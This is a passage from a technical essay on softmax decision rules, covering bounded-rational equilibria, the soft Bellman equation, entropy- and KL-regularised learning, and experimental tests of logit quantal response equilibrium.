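The highest of several noisy estimates is often too high, so an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate may get less utility than it estimated. Optimal predictors largely prevent this. Suppose the agent takes a certain action in a fraction w of problems, and overestimates the action's utility by b on average in those problems. A rival predictor could compute when the agent would take that action and subtract b from the estimate in those cases, which would reduce the average squared error by wb². No rival can improve on an optimal predictor by more than ε, so wb² is at most ε. The overestimates of this action therefore raise the agent's average estimate of what it will get by wb, which is at most √ε.

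The same argument applies to the actions that any other fast strategy would take, so on average the estimates are nearly right for both the agent's choices and the other strategy's. The agent's actions have the highest estimates, so its actual average utility is at most slightly lower than the other strategy's. With two actions and ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

Corollary 2 of Kosoy's post is the corresponding result for games. For problems of size k, the agent's computing budget has an upper limit of 2 to the power (log₂ k)^φ, where φ can grow with k. The agent draws its actual budget at random below this limit, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the budget spread evenly. Under Corollary 2, no player could gain much on average by switching to a strategy with a slightly smaller budget if the other players kept their strategies, and the possible gain shrinks like some power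 of 1/φ.

"Slightly smaller" means that the rival's budget has φ^(1−c) in place of φ, for some c between 0 and 1. With φ = 100, the agent has a 10% chance of drawing less than the rival's limit if c = 1/2, and a 63% chance if c = 0.1. These chances fall as φ grows, but the budgets differ greatly in steps. At k = 16, with φ = 4 and c = 1/2, the agent's limit is 2²⁵⁶ steps and the rival's is about 65,000, or a polynomial in that number. The result describes what happens as problems and budgets grow indefinitely, and doesn't show that a practical program would beat a slightly faster one.

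Kosoy calls the outcome a bounded analogue of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium holds on average over randomly drawn problems, so a player could still do badly on particular ones.

### How well thermalisers do

For thermalisers, free utility replaces expected utility. A thermaliser that applies softmax to optimal estimates gets nearly as much free utility on average as any other strategy with comparable resources (Theorem 2). In a game, it gets nearly as much as any strategy with the smaller budget, given what the other players do (Corollary 4). The entropy in free utility covers all the randomness in the player's choice for a given problem, including any from drawing a budget.

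By the KL identity, choosing with probabilities p instead of the true softmax s costs exactly T D(p‖s). A bound on this divergence therefore limits the damage from prediction errors. Write d(a) for the estimated utility of action a minus its true utility, and let p be the softmax of the estimates. Then

ln(p(a)/s(a)) = d(a)/T − ln(Z′/Z),

where Z′ and Z are the sums of exponentials for the estimates and the true utilities. The ratio Z′/Z is the average of exp(d/T) under s, so its logarithm is at least the smallest d divided by T. The right-hand side is therefore at most (max d − min d)/T for every action, and so is its average, which is D(p‖s). With at least two actions, max d − min d is at most the sum of the sizes of all the errors, which gives Kosoy's Proposition B.3:

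D(p‖s) ≤ Σ |d(a)| / T.

Multiplying by T shows that the agent loses at most Σ |d(a)| in free utility, whatever its temperature.

Take again the three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, with T = 0.2. Suppose the agent underestimates the best action and overestimates the second by the same amount:

| Error in each estimate | Strict maximiser takes the best action | Its loss in expected utility | Thermaliser takes the best action | Its loss in free utility | Kosoy's bound on that loss |
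|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | 0 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | always | 0 | 62% | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | always | 0 | 52% | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| 0.11 | never | 0.2 | 47% | 0.029 | 0.22 |

The actual losses are well below the bound because a thermaliser's loss from small errors grows with the square of those errors. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding limits the loss to (max d − min d)²/(8T), which is 0.030 in the last row.

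A strict maximiser's loss is also limited, to at most twice the largest error. So the main advantage of softmax is for the other players, who have to predict this one. When the error rises from 0.09 to 0.11, the strict maximiser switches actions completely, while the thermaliser's probabilities change by only five percentage points. If another player's estimates of its own utilities depend on this behaviour, the strict maximiser's switch would make them badly wrong, but the thermaliser's small change would leave them nearly right.

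Kosoy's guarantee is weaker for thermalisers than for strict maximisers in that its error term is of the order of the fourth root of ε instead of the square root. For ε = 0.0001, these roots are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplying by constants.

### What the temperature saves

Kosoy's general existence theorem for predictor systems lets the predictors use random advice, a string drawn from a suitable probability distribution. Matching pennies with unequal prizes shows why strict maximisers might need it. At the Nash equilibrium, a good predictor gives Column's two actions almost the same estimate. If the estimates were exactly equal, Kosoy's maximiser would choose each action equally often, but at equilibrium Column plays Left only one time in ten. The estimates therefore have to vary slightly so that Left's is higher one time in ten, and random advice can make them do so.

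Random advice is drawn from a distribution, which can take far more information to describe than a short string could record. For example, there are about a million strings of 20 bits, so a distribution over them can involve about a million probabilities. Kosoy shows that deterministic advice, which is a single fixed string for each problem size and budget, is enough for thermalisers, provided all the players have the same φ and their temperatures do not fall too fast as problems grow.

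The proof of this result (Theorem 3) starts from a system with random advice. For each player, Kosoy takes a predictor that uses deterministic advice and is optimal for the utilities this system produces. Since optimal predictors nearly agree, the new predictors give nearly the same estimates as the old ones. If small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in everyone's utilities, the new predictors are still optimal when all players use them together.

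Theorem 4 shows that softmax meets this last requirement. When a player's estimates change, the KL divergence between its old and new choices is at most the sum of the changes divided by T. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits how much its choice probabilities can change, and therefore how much the other players' expected utilities can change. If utilities are between 0 and 1, the square of the change in another player's expected utility is at most the sum of the changes in the estimates divided by 2T. Argmax, the strict maximiser's rule, has no such limit, because an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can reverse the choice.

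In the game with unequal prizes at T = 1, an error of 0.01 in Column's estimate of the gap between its actions changes its probability of playing Left by only about 0.002. Softmax converts the gap into the right probability, so Column can mix correctly without a carefully arranged pattern of tiny errors.

T can fall to 0 as long as 1/T grows more slowly than the fourth root of φ. Kosoy's bound on how far choices move is loose, but using the sharper limit of 1/(4T), derived earlier, in the same argument gives the same condition. A thermaliser's expected utility is within T ln n of its free utility, so slowly cooling thermalisers come close to the performance of strict maximisers without random advice. However, the cooling is very slow, because multiplying φ by 10,000 lets T fall to about a tenth of its earlier value at best, and φ is an exponent within the exponent of the computing budget.

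### Large games and mutual consistency

A commenter on the post thought that Kosoy's approach was roughly right and would be better to work with than reflective oracles. The commenter also found the theorems hard to follow, and asked whether the theorems could be used to work out what very rational players should do in large games. No known algorithm finds even an approximate Nash equilibrium of every game in polynomial time, so fast players presumably can't always compute one.

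Kosoy replied that the theorems do not address this difficulty, because they keep the number of actions fixed. The hard part in these games is computing the payoffs from the problem x, not finding an equilibrium once the payoffs are known. If the number of actions grew too, a method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta could find an approximate equilibrium in time that grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

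The theorems also show that a consistent set of predictors exists, but not how separate agents would find it. In the coordination game at T = 0.25, both players almost always choose A under one pair of predictors and B under another. If one player has the predictor for A and the other has the predictor for B, both predict badly. Nothing in the construction makes independently built agents choose matching predictors.

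The post's appendices give the proofs for games but omit some steps as analogous to earlier proofs. Kosoy's paper on estimators proves many of the results about single predictors in full. Kosoy planned to adapt the method to a decision rule that would produce metathreat equilibria.

### Players that learn to predict one another

Players can also start without knowing one another's strategies and learn them as they play. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that play in infinitely repeated games approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player acts optimally on its beliefs and gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. Game theorists call the second condition a grain of truth.

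The condition is hard to meet for a large set of strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one set consists of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and always defect afterwards. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its own best strategy is also in the set. But if the player also allows for an opponent that copies its last move, its best strategy may no longer be in the set. Players then rule out strategies that rational opponents would use.

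*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the work of Leike and colleagues on this problem. It uses the set of all strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. This set includes all ordinary computable strategies, as well as best replies to beliefs about the whole set. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

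Optimal play may not be enough if the players don't know the game either. A player that believes an action could do permanent harm may never try it, and so never learn that it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues use a form of Thompson sampling instead. The player draws one possible environment at random according to its beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is within a given small distance of a best response tends to 1. The players need not know at the start whether they have opponents, or how many.

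Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so these strategies can be too. A program can approximate them as closely as desired, but there is no bound on how long this takes. Kosoy's players have bounded time and depend on advice instead.

The players in these results also need exact ties to randomise. Foster and Young showed that if small random amounts drawn from a continuous range are added to the payoffs, rational players almost never face an exact tie. They then stop randomising, and either fail to predict one another or fail to act on their predictions. The result of Wyeth and colleagues avoids this because the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Thermalisers would not need an exact tie, because they randomise even between actions of different value.

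Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, better than it suits strangers.

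## Decisions taken in sequence

An agent that makes several decisions in a row must judge each action partly by where it leads. Write r(s,a) for the reward that action a brings at once in situation s, and V(s′) for the value of the situation s′ that follows. The action's expected utility is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E averages over chance and γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A thermaliser takes action a with probability p(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T). This leaves open what a situation is worth to an agent that will choose by softmax once it gets there.

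One possibility is to count only the rewards that the agent can expect:

V(s) = Σ p(a|s) Q(s,a).

Game theorists use this formula in agent logit equilibrium, which *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* introduced for games with several moves, so we can call it the agent logit rule. The alternative is to add T times the entropy of the choice to be made there:

V(s) = Σ p(a|s) Q(s,a) + T H(p) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/T).

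This is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a strict maximiser, has the largest Q(s,a) on the right instead of the soft maximum. Pitis's theorem about the value of being able to choose leads to the soft version.

Both rules give the same probabilities at the last decision but differ at earlier ones, when an agent decides whether to go somewhere that offers many options or few.

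### One door or four

Suppose a hall leads to two rooms. One room has a single door and the other has four, every door hides a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. Under the agent logit rule both rooms are worth 1, so the agent enters each half the time. Under the soft Bellman equation the room with four doors is worth 1 + T ln 4, and the odds of entering it are

exp(T ln 4 / T) = 4.

The agent therefore enters that room four times out of five. This holds at any temperature T, because the bonus for having options is proportional to T and the agent divides it by T when it chooses. The agent would be indifferent between the rooms if the reward behind the single door were higher by T ln 4, which is 0.277 at T = 0.2.

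At a rate of four times out of five, the agent opens each of the five doors equally often, as it would if they all opened off the hall. In any problem without chance or discounting, choosing step by step likewise gives the same probabilities as choosing once among whole paths. The soft Bellman probability of an action is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/T), where Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + V(s′). When we multiply these probabilities along a path, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the path's probability is proportional to exp(total reward/T). When outcomes are random, the agent averages over them before taking exponentials, so it does not overrate actions that might turn out well by luck.

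If five equally good doors are split between two rooms, one with a single door and the other with four, an agent using the agent logit rule opens the single door half the time when it has to pick a room first. It would open that door one time in five if all five doors opened off the hall. The invariance principle in game theory says the arrangement should make no difference, because the agent can reach the same outcomes either way. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* reports that agent logit equilibrium systematically contradicts this principle.

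Even if the whole plan is chosen at the outset, the probabilities depend on how we count plans. If a plan is a path to a door, there are five plans, and softmax gives the four-door room a probability of 4/5. Game theorists usually require a plan to specify an action at every decision point, including those the plan would never reach. There are then eight plans, since a plan to enter the one-door room must also specify one of the four doors in the other room. Four of the eight lead to each room, so the probability of entering the four-door room returns to one half.

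### Whether people prefer the room with more doors

*Evidence for entropy maximisation in human free choice behaviour* (Rens, Lancia and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of a version of this problem. In the first, participants moved through a virtual environment, choosing first a room and then a door. One room always offered two usable doors, and the other offered only one. A model that values entropy as well as reward predicted their choices better than expected utility alone. In the second study, people choosing between a room with three doors and a room with four preferred the one with four and felt freer in it. When rewards are equal, the soft Bellman equation predicts that people enter the two-door room 67% of the time in the first study and the four-door room 57% of the time in the second.

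People can prefer having options without preferring entropy. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar two-stage task that can separate the two preferences. In each round, 58 people first decided between a branch where they could choose one of two pictures and a branch where the computer made them take a particular one. Each picture paid out with a fixed probability, which they had learned in training. The better picture in the free branch always paid as often as the one in the forced branch, but the worse picture varied between blocks of rounds.

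The soft Bellman equation predicts the odds of entering the free branch from p, the probability that someone who reaches it takes the better picture. The sum of exponentials there is 1/p times the better picture's exponential, so the odds of entering are 1/p to 1. We can work out p from the rewards people collected. In the middle block, they won 73.0% of the time after entering the free branch, which implies that they took the better picture about 96% of the time.

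| Chance of reward in the free branch | Chance in the forced branch | Took the better picture | Entered the free branch | Soft Bellman prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 | no better picture | 65% | 67% |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.75 | 96% | 62% | 51% |
| 1 or 0 | 1 | 99% | 66% | 50% |

The prediction is good only when the pictures are equal. In the last block the second picture was worthless and people hardly ever took it, so their choice had almost no entropy. Yet they liked having the choice just as much. The agent logit rule does even worse, since it never predicts more than one half.

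In a second experiment, 36 people had to give up rewards to keep the free choice. The two pictures in the free branch had reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. As the forced branch's reward probability rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.95, the share of people entering the free branch fell from 68% to 49% and 39%. Munuera and colleagues estimated the point of indifference at 0.88, so the choice was worth about 0.13 to the average person. The decline from 68% to 39% fits a temperature of about 0.17, at which the soft Bellman bonus for this pair of pictures would be only 0.008. Averaging over people who differ probably makes the decline look more gradual than it is for each person. Individual temperatures would then be lower, which would make the bonus smaller still.

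Munuera and colleagues explain their results with models in which people overvalue rewards they obtain by choosing. In those models, 28% of the participants were also sensitive to the worst outcome a free choice could bring, which made choice less attractive to them as the risk grew. *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* tests the hypothesis that people value flexible control and so prefer gambling rooms where they choose for themselves and the available actions lead to different outcomes. Entropy could not explain this preference either, because an agent choosing between two equally good actions has an entropy of ln 2 whether or not their outcomes differ.

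### Decision points that play rarely reaches

Agent logit equilibrium is named for a game-theory device that treats each decision point as a separate player, or agent, with the payoffs of the person who moves there. Each agent chooses by softmax, using the expected utilities that apply once play has reached its decision point, which makes a large difference at points that play rarely reaches.

Suppose an opponent makes a certain move one time in a hundred, and the right reply to it yields 1 more unit of utility than the wrong one. Two complete plans that differ only in this reply differ by 0.01 in expected utility. At T = 0.2, a thermaliser choosing between the plans picks the better one with odds of exp(0.05) to 1, or 51% of the time. If it waits until the opponent has made the move, the difference is 1, the odds are exp(5) to 1, and it picks the right reply 99.3% of the time. In the previous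 game with U and D, the weakly dominated action survived because its disadvantage was likewise multiplied by the probability that the choice would matter.

The outcome also changes in Zhang's game, in which player 2 can pay to fine player 1 for not giving. At T = 0.5, a player 2 who decides only after a refusal faces the full cost of 1 for fining, and fines with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)) = 0.12 instead of 0.47. With a fine of 5, refusing then costs player 1 only 0.60 on average, which is less than the cost of giving, so player 1 gives with probability 0.31 instead of 0.94. As T falls, both probabilities go to 0. Cooperation disappears because it depended on the threat costing player 2 little.

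*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* describes its equilibrium concept as a statistical version of sequential rationality, the requirement that players choose well from every point in the game onwards. In generic games, the logit form selects a single sequential equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's choice at every point is best given reasonable beliefs about how play reached that point.

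Players can also learn from earlier moves how precise an opponent is. *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) extends the concept to players who differ in skill, represented by different temperatures, and lets them revise their beliefs about one another. For example, suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a temperature of 0.2 or 1 and, choosing between two actions, makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1. The mistake has a probability of 0.007 at the lower temperature and 0.27 at the higher one. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the opponent is the less precise kind from 50% to 98%.

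### An agent that must predict its own later choices

The agent logit rule treats each decision point as a separate player. An agent's best choice now depends on what it will do later, so even a single agent can have several equilibria between its present and future choices.

Suppose an agent at T = 1 can stop, which pays 0 and ends everything, or continue, which pays 0.2 and brings it back to the same decision, with γ = 0.98. A strict maximiser always continues and gets 0.2/0.02 = 10. The agent logit rule requires

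V = p × (0.2 + 0.98V), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.2 + 0.98V))).

In one solution, V = 9.98 and the agent continues 99.995% of the time. In another, V = 0.32 and the agent continues only 63% of the time. An agent that expects to stop soon sees little value in continuing, so it stops soon. A third solution, V = 2.85, is unstable. Repeated substitution leads to 0.32 from any starting value below 2.85 and to 9.98 from any value above it.

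In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe is the first example of this kind, a problem with two situations, two actions and the same discount factor. At a temperature of about 0.06, a standard learning program that chose actions by softmax kept jumping between two solutions and never settled on stable values.

The trouble comes from averaging with probabilities that themselves depend on the utilities. Differentiating the agent logit value gives

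∂V/∂Q(a) = p(a) × (1 + (Q(a) − V)/T),

which can be greater than 1. If the better of two actions leads by 2.4T, raising its expected utility by 0.01 raises V by 0.011, because the agent also takes it more often. Multiplying by 0.98 does not bring this back below 0.01, so errors can grow as the agent works backwards. The derivative of the soft maximum is just p(a), and these add up to 1. If no utility changes by more than d, the soft maximum changes by at most d, and discounting shrinks the change. The soft Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution whenever γ stays below 1. In the example, it is 10.002.

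Asadi and Littman recommend a different operator, T times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/T). This equals the soft maximum minus T ln n, where n is the number of options, and it gives the value of a menu when the agent incurs a KL penalty for departing from a uniform default. It also has a single solution, and it adds no bonus for having four equally good doors. An agent with a uniform default in every room would enter the one-door room half the time.

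### Whether cooling raises the actual return

An agent that follows the soft Bellman equation maximises rewards and entropy together, so a colder agent might conceivably collect less reward. Pitis proves that this cannot happen in a finite problem with discounting, and calls the result standard. Let J be the expected discounted sum of rewards and H the expected discounted sum of entropies. Take two temperatures T₁ < T₂ and mark the results of the agent's behaviour at each with 1 and 2. Each behaviour is the best at its own temperature, so

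J₁ + T₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + T₁H₂

J₂ + T₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + T₂H₁.

Adding the two lines gives (T₂ − T₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the hotter agent has at least as much entropy. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ T₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so the colder agent collects at least as much reward.

The agent logit rule has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or enter a room with a million doors, of which one hides a reward of 1 and the rest hide nothing. The table gives the average reward under each rule:

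| Temperature | Agent logit | Soft Bellman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.04 |
| 0.06 | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

At T = 0.1, an agent using the agent logit rule expects to pick a bad door, so it almost never enters the room. At T = 0.06, it expects to find the good door 95% of the time and enters the room in 29% of cases, where it sometimes gets nothing. Lowering T from 0.1 to 0.06 therefore lowers its average reward. Under the soft Bellman equation, the average reward keeps rising as T falls, but it starts very low because the million options make the room look better than the sure reward.

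Pitis also shows that the total shortfall from the best possible return is at most T ln n/(1 − γ). With three actions, T = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 22, while rewards between 0 and 1 could add up to at most 100. The bound includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) because the agent can lose something at every step.

### When later value is amplified

Some actions, such as investments, make everything that follows worth more. Pitis represents them by a γ above 1 and gives an example with one situation and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and halves the value of what follows. The risky action has a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always taking the safe action is worth 20, since 10 + 20/2 = 20. Taking the risky action once and the safe action from then on is worth only 2 × 20 − 25 = 15, so a strict maximiser avoids the risky action.

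A thermaliser cannot avoid it altogether. The soft Bellman equation for this problem, divided through by exp(V/T), is

exp((10 − V/2)/T) + exp((V − 25)/T) = 1,

where the two terms are the probabilities of the safe and risky actions. At T = 1 the relevant solution is V = 20.01, and at T = 2 it is 20.43, with the agent taking the risky action 10% of the time. The smallest value that the left side can take is the cube root of (27/4) exp(−5/T). Above T = 5/ln(27/4), or about 2.62, this exceeds 1 and there is no finite solution. Repeated substitution then makes V grow for ever.

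At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action one third of the time. The average multiplier on future value is then 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so future value no longer shrinks. The entropy bonuses the agent expects later push it past this threshold because they raise V, and a higher V makes doubling more attractive.

Pitis ensures that a solution exists at every temperature by assuming horizon continuity, which means that the far future eventually stops mattering however the agent behaves. This condition excludes the example rather than solving it, because an agent that always took the risky action would double the weight of the future at every step. A designer who cannot rule out such actions has to keep the temperature low enough for a solution to exist.

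### Training machines with an entropy or KL term

In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which includes the soft actor-critic algorithm, a system learns to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards plus T times the entropy of each choice. Pitis notes that the entropy term helps a system explore, learn faster and cope with disturbances, but adds that other convex penalties also produce workable versions of the soft Bellman equation. A system can gain these practical benefits without valuing options for their own sake.

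When developers fine-tune language models on human preferences, the KL charge for drifting from the original model usually takes the place of the entropy term. If q is the original model's distribution over answers and r is the score of an answer, the best tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(r/T), as with any reference distribution. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, called tokens, so this too is a sequence of decisions. The value of an unfinished answer s is

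V(s) = T ln E_q[exp(r/T)],

where the average is over the ways in which the original model would finish it. The tuned model multiplies the original probability of each next token by exp((V(s′) − V(s))/T), where s′ is the answer with that token added.

Suppose the original model uses two openings equally often, and good answers score 1 while all others score 0. It gives a good answer 20% of the time after one opening and 1% of the time after the other. At T = 0.2, the best tuned model uses the more promising opening 92% of the time and gives a good answer 95% of the time, up from 10.5% for the original model. If it compared the openings only by the average score it would go on to get after each, it would use the promising one 87% of the time. That comparison leaves out the penalty for departing from the original model later on, which is larger after the other opening.

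Training can also drive a system's entropy close to zero before it has found the best behaviour, which is known as entropy collapse. Consider a system that learns by small steps in the direction that raises its objective fastest. It takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, and action 2 is better by g. If ℓ is the log-odds of action 1, the slope of expected reward plus T times entropy with respect to ℓ is

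−p(1 − p)(g + Tℓ).

Both terms push the system towards action 2, but both are multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a system that has settled on the worse action corrects itself very slowly. The entropy term is therefore better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. Updating the log-odds directly, as in the entropy-regularised learning described earlier for games, removes the factor. But the system then needs a good estimate of g, which is hard to get when it tries action 2 only once in a thousand choices.

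## Whether people choose this way: laboratory evidence

To test whether people choose by softmax, an experimenter has to know how much they value each action. Most experimenters pay subjects money and assume that utility equals the payment, so they only have to estimate the temperature.

### Estimating the temperature

Suppose one action is worth 0.2 more than another, and a person choosing between them 100 times takes the better one 73 times. If p is the softmax probability of the better action, the probability of this result is proportional to p⁷³(1 − p)²⁷. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the temperature is the value that makes this probability largest. The maximum is at p = 0.73, which gives T = 0.2/ln(73/27), or about 0.20.

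With more than two actions, one temperature usually can't match every frequency. Write n(a) for the number of times the person took action a, N for the total and s(a) for the softmax probability. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of n(a)(u(a)/T − ln Z), and setting its derivative with respect to 1/T to zero gives

Σ n(a) u(a)/N = Σ s(a) u(a).

The estimate is therefore the temperature at which a thermaliser would earn the same average payoff as the person. Wolpert's observer, who knows only the average payoff, would infer the same temperature. Softmax describes the person's choices only if the frequency of each choice also matches the thermaliser's.

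In a game, an action's expected utility depends on what the other players do. To account for this, McKelvey and Palfrey searched across temperatures for the logit equilibrium that made the recorded play most likely. In 2005, Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed instead calculating what each action would earn on average against the opponents' recorded choice frequencies, then treating those averages as fixed utilities. This avoids solving for equilibria, which is slow in large games. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, warn that this method reduces the game to a separate decision problem for each player and can misrepresent how well logit equilibrium fits.

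*Doing statistical game theory* compares the two methods on simulated players whose true 1/T was 1.5. Over 100 samples of 50 rounds each, the average estimate was 1.50 with the equilibrium method and 1.35 with the shortcut, so the shortcut made the players look noisier than they were. Samples of this size are also too small for a precise estimate, because half of the equilibrium method's estimates fell outside the range 1.05 to 1.88.

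### Matching pennies for money

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit equilibrium to data from earlier experiments, including one by Ochs on a game like the example above of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In Ochs's game, Row gets 4 units if both players choose their first action and 1 unit if both choose their second. Column gets 1 unit if they choose differently. In 1982 money, a unit was worth about 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 cents to Column. At the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses the first action half the time and Column chooses its first action a fifth of the time.

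The table gives the observed and fitted frequencies from a replication in *Doing statistical game theory* that reproduces the 1995 estimates. The last three columns show the misfit, measured as the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the predicted ones, summed over the two players.

| Rounds | Row's first action: observed (fitted) | Column's first action: observed (fitted) | T in cents | Misfit of logit | Misfit of Nash | Misfit of even play |
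|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.53 (0.62) | 0.37 (0.38) | 0.54 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 17–32 | 0.57 (0.61) | 0.39 (0.41) | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.034 |
| 33–48 | 0.61 (0.61) | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| 49–52 | 0.46 (0.50) | 0.29 (0.20) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.100 |

For the first 32 rounds, the Nash equilibrium predicts worse than assuming that each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability. Logit equilibrium can't do worse than either, because it includes both as limits and the temperature is chosen to fit each block best. Its fit in rounds 33 to 48 is more impressive, because a single temperature reproduces both players' frequencies almost exactly.

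The replication gives a log-likelihood of −2,796 for the first block, while the published value is −1,747. The two values would agree if McKelvey and Palfrey had counted 1,280 choices per player rather than 2,048. The estimated temperature is the same for either count.

The falling temperature is weak evidence of learning, because the estimate rises before it falls and the final zero comes from only four rounds. In those rounds Row chose the first action 45.5% of the time, while every logit equilibrium at a positive, finite temperature puts it above 50%, so the closest available fit was the Nash equilibrium, at temperature zero. The shortcut method gives an infinite temperature for the same four rounds, because each player chose the higher-earning action, given how the opponent actually played, less than half the time. The closest softmax can come to that is choosing each action half the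 time.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) note in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that other experimenters have also found that the best-fitting noise level changes as players gain experience.

In the first 48 rounds, Row chose the action with the larger prize more than half the time, contrary to the Nash prediction. Economists call this the own-payoff effect, because the player's own prize influences how they play. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) lists three more experiments on games of this kind that found the same effect.

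The traveller's dilemma shows a larger departure from Nash. Two players each name an amount, both receive the lower of the two, and whoever named it also gets a bonus. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest amount allowed, whatever the size of the bonus. In experiments by Capra and colleagues in 1999, people named lower amounts when the bonus was larger. Logit equilibrium predicts this, because a player who is undercut loses little when the bonus is small, and high amounts become more attractive to each player when the other also names high amounts. For some bonuses, logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the top of the range, the opposite end from the Nash equilibrium.

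### Higher stakes and other games

If the temperature is fixed, the predicted choice probabilities depend on the size of the stakes. In the earlier game with prizes of 9 and 1 at T = 1, multiplying every payoff by 4 would lower Row's probability of Top from 0.89 to 0.74 and Column's probability of Left from 0.31 to 0.13, while the Nash probabilities would stay at 0.5 and 0.1.

In an experiment published in 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber scaled the payoffs in matching pennies games. According to Haile and colleagues, logit equilibrium did not fit the data with one temperature for both players, so the experimenters proposed a separate one for each.

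Other evidence counts against a temperature that stays fixed when the stakes change. Goeree and colleagues cite work by Laury and Holt, who raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred and found that choices became no less variable, whereas a thermaliser with a fixed T would have become far more precise. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that one fixed noise distribution predicted poorly across the games they studied, and suggested that the noise varies with the scale of the payoffs. But Capra and colleagues explained how play changed with the bonus in the traveller's dilemma without re-estimating the noise for each bonus.

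Goeree and colleagues describe an alternative for positive payoffs, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its payoff raised to a fixed power. This is Luce's rule with a different measure of strength. With a power of 4.48, actions worth 1 and 0.8 have odds of 2.7 to 1, the same as under softmax at T = 0.2. Multiplying both payoffs by ten doesn't change the power rule's odds. Adding 1 to the original payoffs lowers those odds to 1.6 to 1, but doesn't change the softmax odds. The power rule suits a person who would avoid a 25-cent error when deciding about pennies but might easily make one when deciding about hundreds of dollars.

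The temperature also varies between games with similar stakes. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated 1/T at about 1.3 for O'Neill's game, in which each player had four actions and the gap between winning and losing was about 9 cents. They estimated it at about 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's game, which had five actions and a gap of about 11 on the converted scale. The second temperature is about five times the first, so an estimate from one game is a poor guide to play in another.

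Some of these failures may come from treating money as utility. In a 2003 study, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey gave each player a safe and a risky action. Logit equilibrium with money as utility predicts that players choose the risky action more often, but they chose the safe one more often. The model fitted once the researchers also estimated how much the players disliked risk. Adding risk aversion is reasonable, since many people dislike risk, but each additional parameter makes the model harder to refute.

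### Whether any behaviour could refute the model

Quantal response equilibrium in its general form adds a random error to the expected utility of each action, and logit equilibrium is the case with independent Gumbel errors. Haile and colleagues prove that without this restriction the general form can fit any choice frequencies in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. There are always errors with an average of zero that make those frequencies an equilibrium.

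Such errors are easy to construct. Suppose action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 2, but a person takes a 90% of the time. Let b have no error, and let a's error be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, and a's value plus its error exceeds b's value 90% of the time.

Requiring the errors of a and b to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can depend on each other. For example, b's error could be drawn evenly from 0 to 20, and a's error could be 2 higher, with anything above 20 wrapping round to the bottom of the range. Both errors are then spread evenly over the range, and subtracting 10 from each gives them an average of zero. Yet a's error is 2 higher than b's nine times out of ten, which is enough for a to win.

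The same construction works in a game, because the expected utility of each action is just a number once we know how the opponents played. A good fit in one game is therefore uninformative unless we restrict the errors. Haile and colleagues conclude that experimenters need other ways of testing the model, not that it is wrong.

Goeree and colleagues respond by restricting how choices depend on expected utilities, whatever produces the errors. They call an equilibrium regular if it meets four conditions:

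- Every action has positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected utilities.
- Raising one action's expected utility, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
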